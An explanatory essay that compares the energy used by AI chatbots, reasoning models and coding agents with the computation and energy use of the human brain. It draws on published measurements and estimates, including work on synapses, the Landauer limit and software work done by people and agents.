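Newer chips usually use less energy, though less reliably than their specifications might suggest. At the same maximum delay between tokens, the newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35 percent. The B200's energy use ranged from 82 percent below the H100's to 53 percent above it. The H100 sometimes used less energy when users needed fast replies, because splitting the model across several H100s allowed larger batches within the time limit.

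### The energy of a chatbot reply

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates the energy of a typical reply from the speed and power use of well-run servers. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median is 0.31 Wh, and half of all queries use between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. These figures are for replies with a median length of 300 tokens. The median rises to 3.91 Wh when the model writes 5,000 tokens, as it might when working through a hard problem, according to David Mytton's summary of the study, *Energy use of AI inference*. The often-quoted figures of 0.34 and 4.32 Wh come from an earlier version of the study.

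Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt in May 2025, which is close to the Microsoft estimate. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 58 percent of it to the AI chips, 25 percent to the ordinary processors and memory, 10 percent to standby machines, and 8 percent to cooling and other overheads. They report that the median prompt's energy use had fallen 33-fold in a year. In 2026, Google was still citing this measurement, with a warning that the number will change as the models and people's use of them change.

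Both companies sell AI services and so have an interest in reporting low figures, but independent estimates are fairly close to theirs. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

The median energy per query can be well below the average because a minority of long replies use much more energy than the rest. In the Microsoft study, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.73 Wh each, more than twice the median. If a tenth of the queries were long, the daily total would rise to about 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

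Some published estimates are far higher because they assume that a chip serves one person at a time. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of the same 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. The model used about 1.7 Wh per prompt in one and 0.28 Wh in the other. The benchmark with the higher figure processes one prompt at a time, which makes models easier to compare but does not resemble a busy commercial service. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that such assumptions have inflated prominent figures by a factor of 4 to 20.

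Arithmetic accounts for little of a reply's energy. Ostrovsky's round number of 10¹⁴ FLOP per reply would take 52 joules (0.014 Wh) at the H100's rate, about a twentieth of the Microsoft median.

### Similar scores, very different energy use

The energy used to generate an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and these two factors vary almost independently. Yang and Armour ran 86 freely downloadable models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, science, coding and tool use. They measured the GPUs' energy use while keeping them busy throughout. The number of tokens per attempt varied 6- to 14-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, but models that generated more tokens did not consistently use more or less energy per token.

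Two of Google's Gemma models generated nearly the same number of tokens, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Ranking models' energy use by token count alone put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order.

Models that used more energy did not always give better answers either. Granite-4.2-30b, which reasoned before answering, scored 77.6 on average, while a Gemma model that answered directly scored 79.5 with a 27th of the energy. Among models that scored above 80 percent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the energy used per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh.

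The number of parameters is an even weaker guide to energy use than the number of tokens, in part because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports that a Qwen model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token consumed 3.56 times as much energy per token as one that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion. Energy use wasn't proportional to the number of parameters used per token either, since the first model used more than ten times as many. A third Qwen model, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, consumed more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model because it needed more GPUs to hold all its parameters.

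### Models that reason at length

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Across the models in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, an answer to a graduate-level science question averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, compared with 717 tokens and 184 joules for a conversational reply. The science answer was about ten times as long but used about 25 times as much energy, because each token also took more energy. These figures include only the GPUs' energy. Multiplying them by about 1.7, Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy, gives 2.2 Wh for the science answer and 0.09 Wh for the reply.

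Yang and Armour tested 44 pairs in which the same model ran with and without reasoning, to separate the effect of reasoning from differences between models. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but eight models scored lower with reasoning. Some of those losses came from a limit on answer length, which cut off an average of 17 percent of the reasoning models' answers. Raising the limit improved scores in mathematics and coding but used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

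The last tokens of these long answers used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. Luo and colleagues, however, found that the energy per token was nearly the same whether or not their model reasoned. Batching probably explains the difference. Luo and colleagues' server handled one problem at a time, so all the energy used to load the parameters already went to a single token, and a somewhat larger cache added little. On a busy server, larger caches leave room for fewer simultaneous requests, so the energy used to load the parameters is divided among fewer tokens.

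A small model can use more energy by reasoning than a larger one does by answering directly. In *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. It used 120 to 150 times as much energy when it reasoned step by step as when it answered directly. An 8-billion-parameter model that answered directly was more accurate and used only 35 to 65 percent more energy than the small model did without reasoning. The researchers again ran one request at a time, so the exact ratios would not apply to a busy service.

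### Long runs by AI agents

An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, using tools such as file searches and test programs between calls. Luo and colleagues measured the energy an agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent used an average of 830 watt-hours (2,989 kilojoules) per task, about ten times the 87 watt-hours the same model used to reason through a competition maths problem. At the server's average power, a task would take about 35 minutes.

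The agent used 58 joules for each token it wrote, 63 times as much as the server used when it was busy with short requests. Most of that difference comes from running one request at a time, since maths problems run that way used 32 times as much energy per token as the busy server. The remaining factor of two comes from the coding work. The agent had to process more and more text as the task went on, and the GPUs still drew about 150 watts while they sat nearly idle during tests and other commands. A company serving thousands of agents could use that idle time for other customers' requests, so 0.83 kilowatt-hours is the energy used on an unshared server, not a typical commercial figure.

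Outsiders can't measure the energy that chips use to run agents on commercial services, but they can count the tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model read or wrote nearly a billion tokens, and 94.8 percent of them were earlier text that it reread from the cache. It reread about 260 tokens for every one it wrote.

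The energy this took depends almost entirely on how much energy rereading uses. EcoLogits, a public estimation tool that ignores input tokens, gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. A model that includes the energy used for rereading gives about 250 kilowatt-hours. Averaged over the engineer's 752 requests, these totals are about 13 and 330 watt-hours per request.

The lower figure is probably too low, because rereading earlier text takes time and energy. In tests on three open models, the time to write each token rose almost linearly with the length of the preceding text. The higher figure is also weakly supported. Rereading makes up about 90 percent of it, but the researchers calibrated their model on requests of about 1,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth the length of the requests considered here. If memory traffic is assumed to use energy at the rate of an H100 running at full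 power, the estimate falls by a factor of 3.2 under one reading of their formula, but by only 7 percent under another. They conclude that their figures are at or near the top of the plausible range.

Starting each task in a new session would have cut the higher estimate by about 60 percent, because the agent would not have had to reread earlier work. The saving would be smaller if the agent had to look up information from earlier sessions again. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured several agent designs on software tasks and found that more elaborate agents also tend to use more energy.

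### What the figures leave out

The system boundary differs from one figure to the next.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, 0.24 Wh per prompt | AI chips, rest of the server, spare machines, cooling | Training, external network, users' devices |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 0.31 Wh per query | Servers at high load, data-centre overhead | Training, agents' tools |
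| *Where Do the Joules Go?*, 184 to 4,625 joules per answer | GPUs at high load | Rest of the server, cooling, spare machines, training |
| Luo and colleagues, 0.83 kWh per coding task | One whole server | Data-centre cooling, training |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, 250 kWh for ten weeks | Estimated server energy, data-centre overhead | Engineer's computer, network, spare machines, training |

Spare capacity can matter more than Google's 10 percent suggests. According to *Position*, operators usually get 30 to 70 percent of a system's possible output, because demand is uneven and batching is imperfect. Tests on fully loaded GPUs therefore show a best case, which a small company with few users is especially unlikely to match.

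The figures in the table exclude the energy used to make the chips. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions from manufacture separately. With average American electricity, including manufacture raised their lower estimate for the ten weeks from 40.4 to 41.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, an increase of less than 2 percent. On Sweden's much cleaner grid, the same 0.7 kilograms would be about a sixth of the total. Google Cloud, which counts emissions over the whole life of its AI chips, reports a 3.7-fold improvement in carbon efficiency from its TPU v5p to the newer Ironwood. Converting these carbon figures into joules would require knowing which energy sources the factories and their suppliers use.

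## Whether brain activity can be converted into computer operations

Engineers can count a chip's operations because they designed them, but neuroscientists disagree about which events in the brain are steps in a computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. Earlier estimates ranged from 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, with the highest based on a simulation that follows individual molecules.

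### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A model with 86 billion parameters is much smaller than a brain with 86 billion neurons. If each of the model's artificial neurons has 10,000 inputs, with one weight per input, the model has only 8.6 million artificial neurons.

A synapse is a better match for a parameter, but it doesn't work the same way every time, as a weight does. A spike may reach a synapse without releasing any transmitter, and the chance of release at a single site ranges from less than 10 percent to more than 90 percent. When transmitter crosses the gap, its effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, so the receiving neuron's response depends on which inputs overlap in time. Recent activity can also strengthen or weaken a synapse for up to a few seconds, and learning can change it for much longer, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs.

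Synapses also seem less precise than parameters, which usually take up 8 or 16 bits. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths, while other work suggests some synapses have only two strengths. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 4.7 bits by 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and estimates that the human brain can store 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest memory among the 170 AI systems in the same review holds 288 gigabytes, less than 1/200 of the lower estimate.

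Parameters and synapses are also used at different rates. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second uses each active parameter 50 times a second, but a typical synapse probably receives no more than about one spike in that time. At that speed, a model with as many active parameters as a brain has synapses would perform at least 50 times as many multiplications as the brain has synaptic events.

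A parameter count also leaves out some of the ways brain cells communicate. Neurons release chemicals that spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, and some neurons pass electric current directly to their neighbours. In zebrafish, astrocytes keep track of failed actions and prompt the animal to change its behaviour. Carlsmith expects such signals to add little to the total computation, since most are slower, rarer or less precise than signals at synapses. This judgement rests largely on what experts tend to emphasise, and nobody has measured how much these signals add.

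### Imitating a single neuron

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a real cortical neuron, to see how much more complicated it is than an artificial one. They needed a network of five to eight layers.

The neuron they imitated was a detailed computer model. It received random patterns of input, and the network had to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. In an earlier version of the study, which Carlsmith describes, a seven-layer network accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only if transmitter arrives when the voltage nearby is already raised. Because of them, neighbouring inputs that arrive together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these channels from the model neuron, a network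 with a single layer between input and output was enough.

This is good evidence that one weighted sum cannot reproduce the model neuron's detailed behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that a neuron can compute what a deep network can. The researchers call their network an upper limit because a smaller one might do as well. Predicting a system can also require abilities that the system lacks. In Carlsmith's example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the neuron's abilities more directly by teaching a real neuron of this type to classify handwritten digits.

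It is also unclear whether the brain depends on millisecond detail. In a 2003 study of another detailed model neuron, a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in the neuron's output, and a single-layer network explained 82 percent.

The shape of a neuron gives another reason to doubt that it performs a huge amount of computation. Its inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and applying a simple function to the sum takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If instead ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, each branch takes 110 FLOP and the cell body takes 20. The total is then 1,120, only 11 percent more. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

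The neuron with ten branches takes about 1.1 million FLOP/s when updated every millisecond. The seven-layer network takes about 20 billion FLOP/s, roughly 18,000 times as much. Using one such network for each of 100 billion neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### How much computing power would match a brain

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. This is different from the number the brain performs, since a computer might do the same tasks in another way. Carlsmith uses four methods, based on the brain's mechanisms, the functions of its parts, physical limits and communication.

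The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to reproduce the signals that cells send one another.

| Part of the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for all synapses** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s to work out when each neuron fires | 100 | 1,000,000 |
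| **FLOP/s for all neurons** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

One FLOP per arriving spike is enough if the spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high estimate of 100 FLOP includes computing how the spike's effect rises and fades, which one engineer estimated at 40 FLOP, and other complications. Learning might take another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which Carlsmith treats as within the same overall range.

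For the neurons, the low figure assumes that a computer applies a simple function to each neuron's inputs 100 times a second. The high figure uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels produce a spike. Simulating a tenth of a millisecond with them takes 120 FLOP, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. A simpler model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, which is 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

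The final range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans a factor of 10,000. For synapses, uncertainty about their number and their firing rate contributes a factor of ten each, and disagreement about how much detail matters contributes a factor of 100. Better measurements of anatomy and firing could therefore remove at most half the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

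The range could be too high if the brain uses many neurons to represent the same thing. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. A computer might need to track only those variables, because its components are far more reliable than single neurons.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, then scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that doing the retina's work takes 100 calculations for each of a million nerve fibres, ten times a second, or 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. More recent artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes need far more computation, and scaling them up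 gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Another estimate starts from image recognition. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. If recognising pictures uses a thousandth of the brain, and a machine would need 100 times the classifier's computation to match people fully, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Both assumptions are guesses. Carlsmith worries that the first may not make sense, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

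The communication method compares how fast brains and computers pass signals between their parts. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals cross connections in the brain 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times per second. The computers it examined make about 1.7 billion such crossings per trillion FLOP. A brain with the same ratio would perform between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the brain's ratio may be different, and Carlsmith did not check the estimate in detail.

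### Synaptic events per joule

Counting synaptic events avoids the question of how many FLOP each one is worth. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second by the number of synapses, then divides by the brain's power:

0.7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 20 W = 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic events per joule

0.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 W = 3.5 × 10¹³ synaptic events per joule

Each event therefore uses 0.03 to 0.29 picojoules. This tenfold range comes only from uncertainty about the number of synapses. With Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 spikes a second, the number of events per joule drops to between 0.8 trillion and 8 trillion. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a much higher range, which corresponds to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the upper half of the mechanistic estimate.

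Comparing these figures with a chip's requires choosing how many computer operations to count for each synaptic event. If each event counts as one multiplication and one addition, the chip figures from the previous section give the following ratios.

| Chip and use | Multiply-and-add pairs per joule | Synaptic events per joule, relative to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100, arithmetic alone | 950 billion | 4 to 37 times as many |
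| B200 running a language model, batch of 512 | 210 billion | 17 to 170 times as many |
| B200 running a language model, one user | about 3 billion | 1,100 to 11,000 times as many |

The brain's energy advantage is modest when the chip does only arithmetic and large when the chip has to fetch a whole model for one user. The brain also serves only one user, but it avoids this fetching because each synapse stores its own strength where the brain uses it. Olin-Ammentorp projects that, if current trends continue, a digital multiplication could take as little energy as a synaptic event within about a decade. Moving parameters would still take additional energy.

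Olin-Ammentorp also calls it reductive to equate transmitter release with a multiplication. The table greatly understates the brain's efficiency if each release is equivalent to 100 FLOP, and overstates it by about as much if it takes a hundred synapses to do the equivalent of one precise multiplication.

### The exaflop claim

Popular accounts often say that the brain performs an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, on 20 watts. That is ten times the top of the mechanistic range and 1,400 to 14,000 times the number of synaptic events per second in the calculation above. To reach an exaflop at one FLOP per event, even 10¹⁵ synapses would each have to receive 1,000 spikes a second. By Lennie's estimate, an average of only 13 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole body uses.

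The same number does appear in estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, and a 2009 study by other researchers gave a higher figure for a real-time simulation. A program that updates 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond performs 10¹⁸ updates a second. If each synapse receives 0.7 spikes a second, no spike is arriving at the synapse in more than 99.9 percent of those updates.

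Simulating a machine part by part can take far more computation than the machine itself performs. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. If simulating each transistor takes one FLOP per tick, simulating the whole chip takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ or so that the chip performs. When programmers simulated the transistors of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original speed on a computer with a clock 1,000 times faster.

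Knowing all the parts of a system does not necessarily reveal the right level at which to describe it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) studied a simulated 6502 microprocessor with the usual methods of neuroscience. They could observe and change anything in it, yet those methods did not reveal how the chip organises its processing. An exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, may be a fair estimate of the computing power needed for one kind of brain simulation, but there is no good evidence that the brain itself performs that many operations.

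### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit on erasing information comes from counting possible states. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value. The laws of thermodynamics allow this loss of possible states only if the surroundings gain at least as many, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

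Each synaptic event uses 10 million to 100 million times the Landauer minimum. Lennie's figure for a human cortical spike, 2.4 billion ATP molecules, is about 90 billion times the minimum. Divided among the roughly 8,750 synapses that respond, this gives a similar result of about 10 million times the minimum per synapse.

Carlsmith's limit method uses the ceiling on bit erasures to estimate a ceiling on FLOP/s. An ordinary operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least 8 bits. At 8 bits per operation, 20 watts would allow at most 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. An efficient conventional design for multiplying 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, which lowers the ceiling to around 10¹⁹.

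These ceilings apply only to machines that erase information. In principle, a reversible computer can keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it erases almost nothing. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted doubt that the brain gains much from reversible computing, because its signals release so much heat, but the Landauer limit alone does not rule it out.

If every neuron performed the arithmetic of the seven-layer network that imitates a neuron, the brain would carry out about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even if all the brain's energy went to this arithmetic, the ceiling would allow only three or four bits to be erased per operation, fewer than an ordinary 8-bit operation erases. A neuron must therefore produce its output in some other way, however many FLOP a digital computer needs to imitate it.

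### How close the brain is to physical limits

Each synaptic event uses millions of times the Landauer minimum, but in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that this minimum is the wrong standard for judging whether the brain wastes energy. Cannell concludes that the brain uses only about ten times as much energy as the best possible conventional computer of the same size, meaning one that turns the energy of its signals into heat instead of recovering it.

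The argument begins with reliability. Heat makes particles jostle one another, which can flip a stored bit. If an energy *E* protects the bit, the chance of an error is roughly

*p* = *e*^(−*E*/*kT*)

At the Landauer minimum, *p* is one half, so the bit is as likely to be wrong as right. Near room temperature, an energy of 0.1 electronvolts lowers *p* to about 2 percent, and 1 electronvolt lowers it to about 2 in 10¹⁷. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, more than 50 times the Landauer minimum.

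Cannell then treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each using this much energy to pass a bit to the next. The brain has roughly a billion metres of fibre, which carry an average of about 10 bits a second. Sending those signals reliably would take about 1 watt.

Synapses also need energy for precision. A synapse represents its strength by how many charged particles cross the membrane, and random variation would obscure the signal if only a few crossed. Cannell estimates that a multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. For all the brain's synaptic events, that comes to 0.1 to 1 watt. Wiring and synapses together would need 1 to 2 watts, about a tenth of what the brain uses.

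A network the size of a brain would be hard to run on a conventional chip because fetching data from memory takes so much energy. Fetching 10¹⁵ bits from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts.

Critics reply that these energy demands come from engineering choices. Moving a bit does not erase it, so sending a signal along a wire has no fixed physical minimum energy. Light or superconducting wires can carry signals with much less loss. Erasing a bit does not have to turn all the energy that protects it into heat, and one reanalysis concluded that reliable erasure could take far less than 1 electronvolt. Cannell answers that optical parts are too bulky for most connections inside a chip and that reversible computers may never be practical, but has agreed that the claim should specify conventional computing. With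 that qualification, the argument hardly applies to very different kinds of machines.

Even for conventional machines, the estimate for synapses has a weakness, which is that it depends heavily on the precision assumed. Each extra bit roughly quadruples the number of particles required, so 8 bits take about 64 times as many as 5. Measurements of some synapses suggest a typical precision of around 5 bits. Cannell chose 8 partly because artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, and partly because the most precise synapses would use most of the energy. Critics also doubt that one multiplication needs the thousands of transmitter molecules and ions that a synapse releases and then has to recover. Cannell replies that a synapse also stores its strength, amplifies the signal and learns. How much of this energy the brain could save depends on how much precision it needs,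 which is unknown.

Cannell uses the argument to suggest that AI hardware will have little room to improve once it matches the brain. But a machine can use more power than a brain. A machine that used 1,000 times as much would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Efficient parts do not guarantee an efficient algorithm either. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers, each up to ten digits long, takes a computer one FLOP but takes a person a great many spikes. The brain of someone who did this in a minute would use 1,200 joules, about 10¹⁵ times what a chip needs for the arithmetic. The brain's methods for seeing or moving are probably much closer to the best possible, because evolution shaped it for those tasks and not for long multiplication. But nobody knows the smallest number of operations those tasks require, so we cannot infer how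 efficiently the brain thinks from the efficiency of a synapse.

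## People and language models on the same work

### Energy per word

People speak at about 200 words a minute, or 0.3 seconds per word, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used significantly less energy.

That result depends on batching. In the earlier example of Qwen 3 32B on a B200, a batch of 512 takes 0.30 joules per word, a twentieth of what a speaker's brain uses. With a single user, the same chip would take about 20 joules per word, more than three times as much as the speaker. By the batching formula, the model and the speaker use the same energy per word at roughly four simultaneous requests, or six if the energy used by the rest of the server and the building is included. Two tokens per word is also a high estimate. *Reconciling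 the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) counts 667 tokens for 500 words, or 1.3 per word, which would cut the models' energy by a third.

The figure for people depends even more on the activity. Olin-Ammentorp notes that speech conveys about ten bits a second, similar to the rate for solving a Rubik's cube or playing video games, so it is not an unusually slow form of human output. But the rate of speech is a poor measure of thought, because a speaker can recite a familiar story or work out a proof at the same speed. For writing, which is much slower, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) assumes 300 words an hour, roughly Mark Twain's output. At that speed, writing a word takes 12 seconds and 240 joules, 40 times as much as speaking one.

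Word count is an equally poor measure of a model's work. The chips used an average of 4,625 joules for each of the science answers described earlier, mostly on long reasoning. If the user read only the final 100 words of such an answer, the chips would have used about 46 joules per word read.

The 6 joules also cover the energy the speaker's brain uses to see, hear and keep the body alive. If we count only the extra power that mental work adds over rest, about one watt, a spoken word takes 0.3 joules, the same as the model at a batch size of 512. That comparison favours the person because the chip's figure includes the power it would draw when idle.

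### Energy per answer

The earlier version of the Microsoft study estimated that an ordinary query uses 0.34 Wh and a long one 4.32 Wh. A 20-watt brain uses the first amount in about one minute and the second in 13 minutes. With the revised median from Oviedo and colleagues, an ordinary query uses as much energy as the brain does in 56 seconds.

Estimates for short answers agree fairly well. The *TokWatt* database lists five independent estimates for ordinary commercial chatbots, ranging from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, or 43 to 76 seconds of a brain's energy use. Its ten estimates for a reasoning answer range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, or 3 minutes to 1.7 hours of a brain's energy use, and nine of them come from a single modelling study.

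The energy a person uses to answer a question depends on how long the answer takes. Recalling the capital of France takes a few seconds and about 0.02 Wh. A typical model reply of 300 tokens is about 225 words long. Saying it aloud would take a person 67 seconds and 0.38 Wh, about as much energy as the model uses. Writing it at 300 words an hour would take 45 minutes and 15 Wh.

Competition mathematics allows a closer comparison, since people and models try to solve the same kind of problem and correct answers are easy to recognise. The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, and a brain uses 60 Wh in that time. That is 4 Wh per correct answer for someone who solves all 15 and 12 Wh for someone who solves five. In Yang and Armour's tests, the GPUs running the models that scored above 80 percent used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer. Per correct answer, the most efficient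 of these models therefore used less energy than the brain of a contestant who solves every problem, and the least efficient used about four times as much as the brain of one who solves five.

### A day of software work

In an eight-hour working day, a person's brain uses 160 Wh and the whole body, at 100 watts, uses 800 Wh. An AI agent's energy use for the same work is harder to determine, since most estimates have to start from token counts.

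*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) gives such estimates for three models on SWE-bench Lite, a related collection to SWE-bench Verified. Dividing the energy per attempt by the share of problems solved gives the energy per solved problem, including the energy used in failed attempts.

| Model | Energy per attempt | Problems solved | Energy per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 Wh | 25% | 9 Wh |
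| GPT-5.3-codex | 29 Wh | 81% | 36 Wh |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 Wh | 69% | 61 Wh |

A brain uses 36 Wh in 1.8 hours, and a whole body uses that much in 22 minutes. GPT-4.1-mini looks best by this measure, but it leaves three-quarters of the problems unsolved, and running it again may not solve them. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that even a small model on a consumer device used about 3 Wh for each coding task it failed, as much as a brain uses in nine minutes.

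Engineers' records of their own work suggest higher energy use than the benchmark does. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimates 41 Wh for a median session with Claude Code and 1,300 Wh for a median working day with two or three agents running at once. Couch assumes that the energy for each kind of token is proportional to its price, and admits that this is crude. As a check, Couch calculated that this equals about 75 Wh per dollar spent. At that rate, Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion would correspond to 85 megawatts for running models, close to a separate estimate of at least 80.

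Zeke Hausfather did a similar calculation in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks, 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. Hausfather's best estimate is 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290, and 3.0 kilowatt-hours per day. Claude helped with the analysis and at first counted every token twice because the files were duplicated. Hausfather caught the mistake only because the total looked too high.

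*TokWatt* also gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent, but it takes the number from Hausfather, so it isn't independent support. Vartziotis and colleagues analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work, for which the two estimation methods give 0.19 and 4.9 kWh per working day. They recommend judging agents by the energy used per successfully completed task, which can't be calculated from any of these personal records.

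This example includes failed attempts and checking time. Suppose a job takes a programmer eight hours, and an agent can attempt it for 150 Wh. The programmer spends half an hour checking each result. The agent succeeds four times out of five, about the best rate in the table, and when it fails the programmer does the whole job. The programmer works an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.1 hours per job. If *P* is the power, in watts, that we count for the programmer, the job takes 8*P* watt-hours without the agent and an average of 150 + 2.1*P* watt-hours with it.

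| What counts for the person | Power | Person alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's increase over rest | 1 W | 8 Wh | 152 Wh |
| Whole brain | 20 W | 160 Wh | 192 Wh |
| Whole body | 100 W | 800 Wh | 360 Wh |
| Body and a 75-watt laptop | 175 W | 1,400 Wh | 518 Wh |
| Average American's home electricity | 507 W | 4,056 Wh | 1,215 Wh |

The agent saves energy if *P* is more than 25 watts, which is between the power of a brain and a body. Across Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh, this threshold varies from 10 to 49 watts. The agent could therefore use more or less energy than the brain alone, but it uses less than the whole body throughout the range.

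The example may favor the agent by assuming that one prompt can replace a day's work. Hausfather typed about 20 prompts a day, and few of them can have replaced that much work. If the job takes four prompts instead of one, the threshold rises to about 100 watts, and the agent no longer uses less energy than the whole body.

Agents also don't necessarily replace hours of human work. Couch and Hausfather kept working while their agents ran, so the agents' energy use added to their own. Counting 100 watts for the body, Couch's day took 2,100 Wh in total and Hausfather's took 3,800 Wh. To use no more energy per piece of work than without agents, Couch would have to get 2.6 times as much done, and Hausfather 4.8 times as much. Neither measured how much more they got done with agents.

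### Writing and illustration

Published comparisons of people and AI mostly measure carbon emissions, and they include emissions from far more than the person's body. Tomlinson and colleagues took the average American's emissions from all activities, about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and assigned a share to each hour of writing. A 250-word page, which takes 50 minutes to write, accounts for about 1,400 grams for an American writer and 180 grams for a writer in India.

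They estimated emissions of 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query, mostly from training, and 1.6 grams for a query to BLOOM, another language model of that period. The person's emissions were therefore 130 to 1,500 times as high. For illustrations, which they assumed take a professional 3.2 hours, the ratio was 310 to 2,900.

Converting the illustration estimate to energy gives a much smaller gap. An illustrator's brain uses 64 Wh in 3.2 hours. Tomlinson and colleagues' highest estimate for an image from the AI service Midjourney was about 4.5 Wh, and *TokWatt* now gives 1.2 Wh for a typical image. The brain uses about 14 to 53 times as much energy as the machine if the client accepts the first image.

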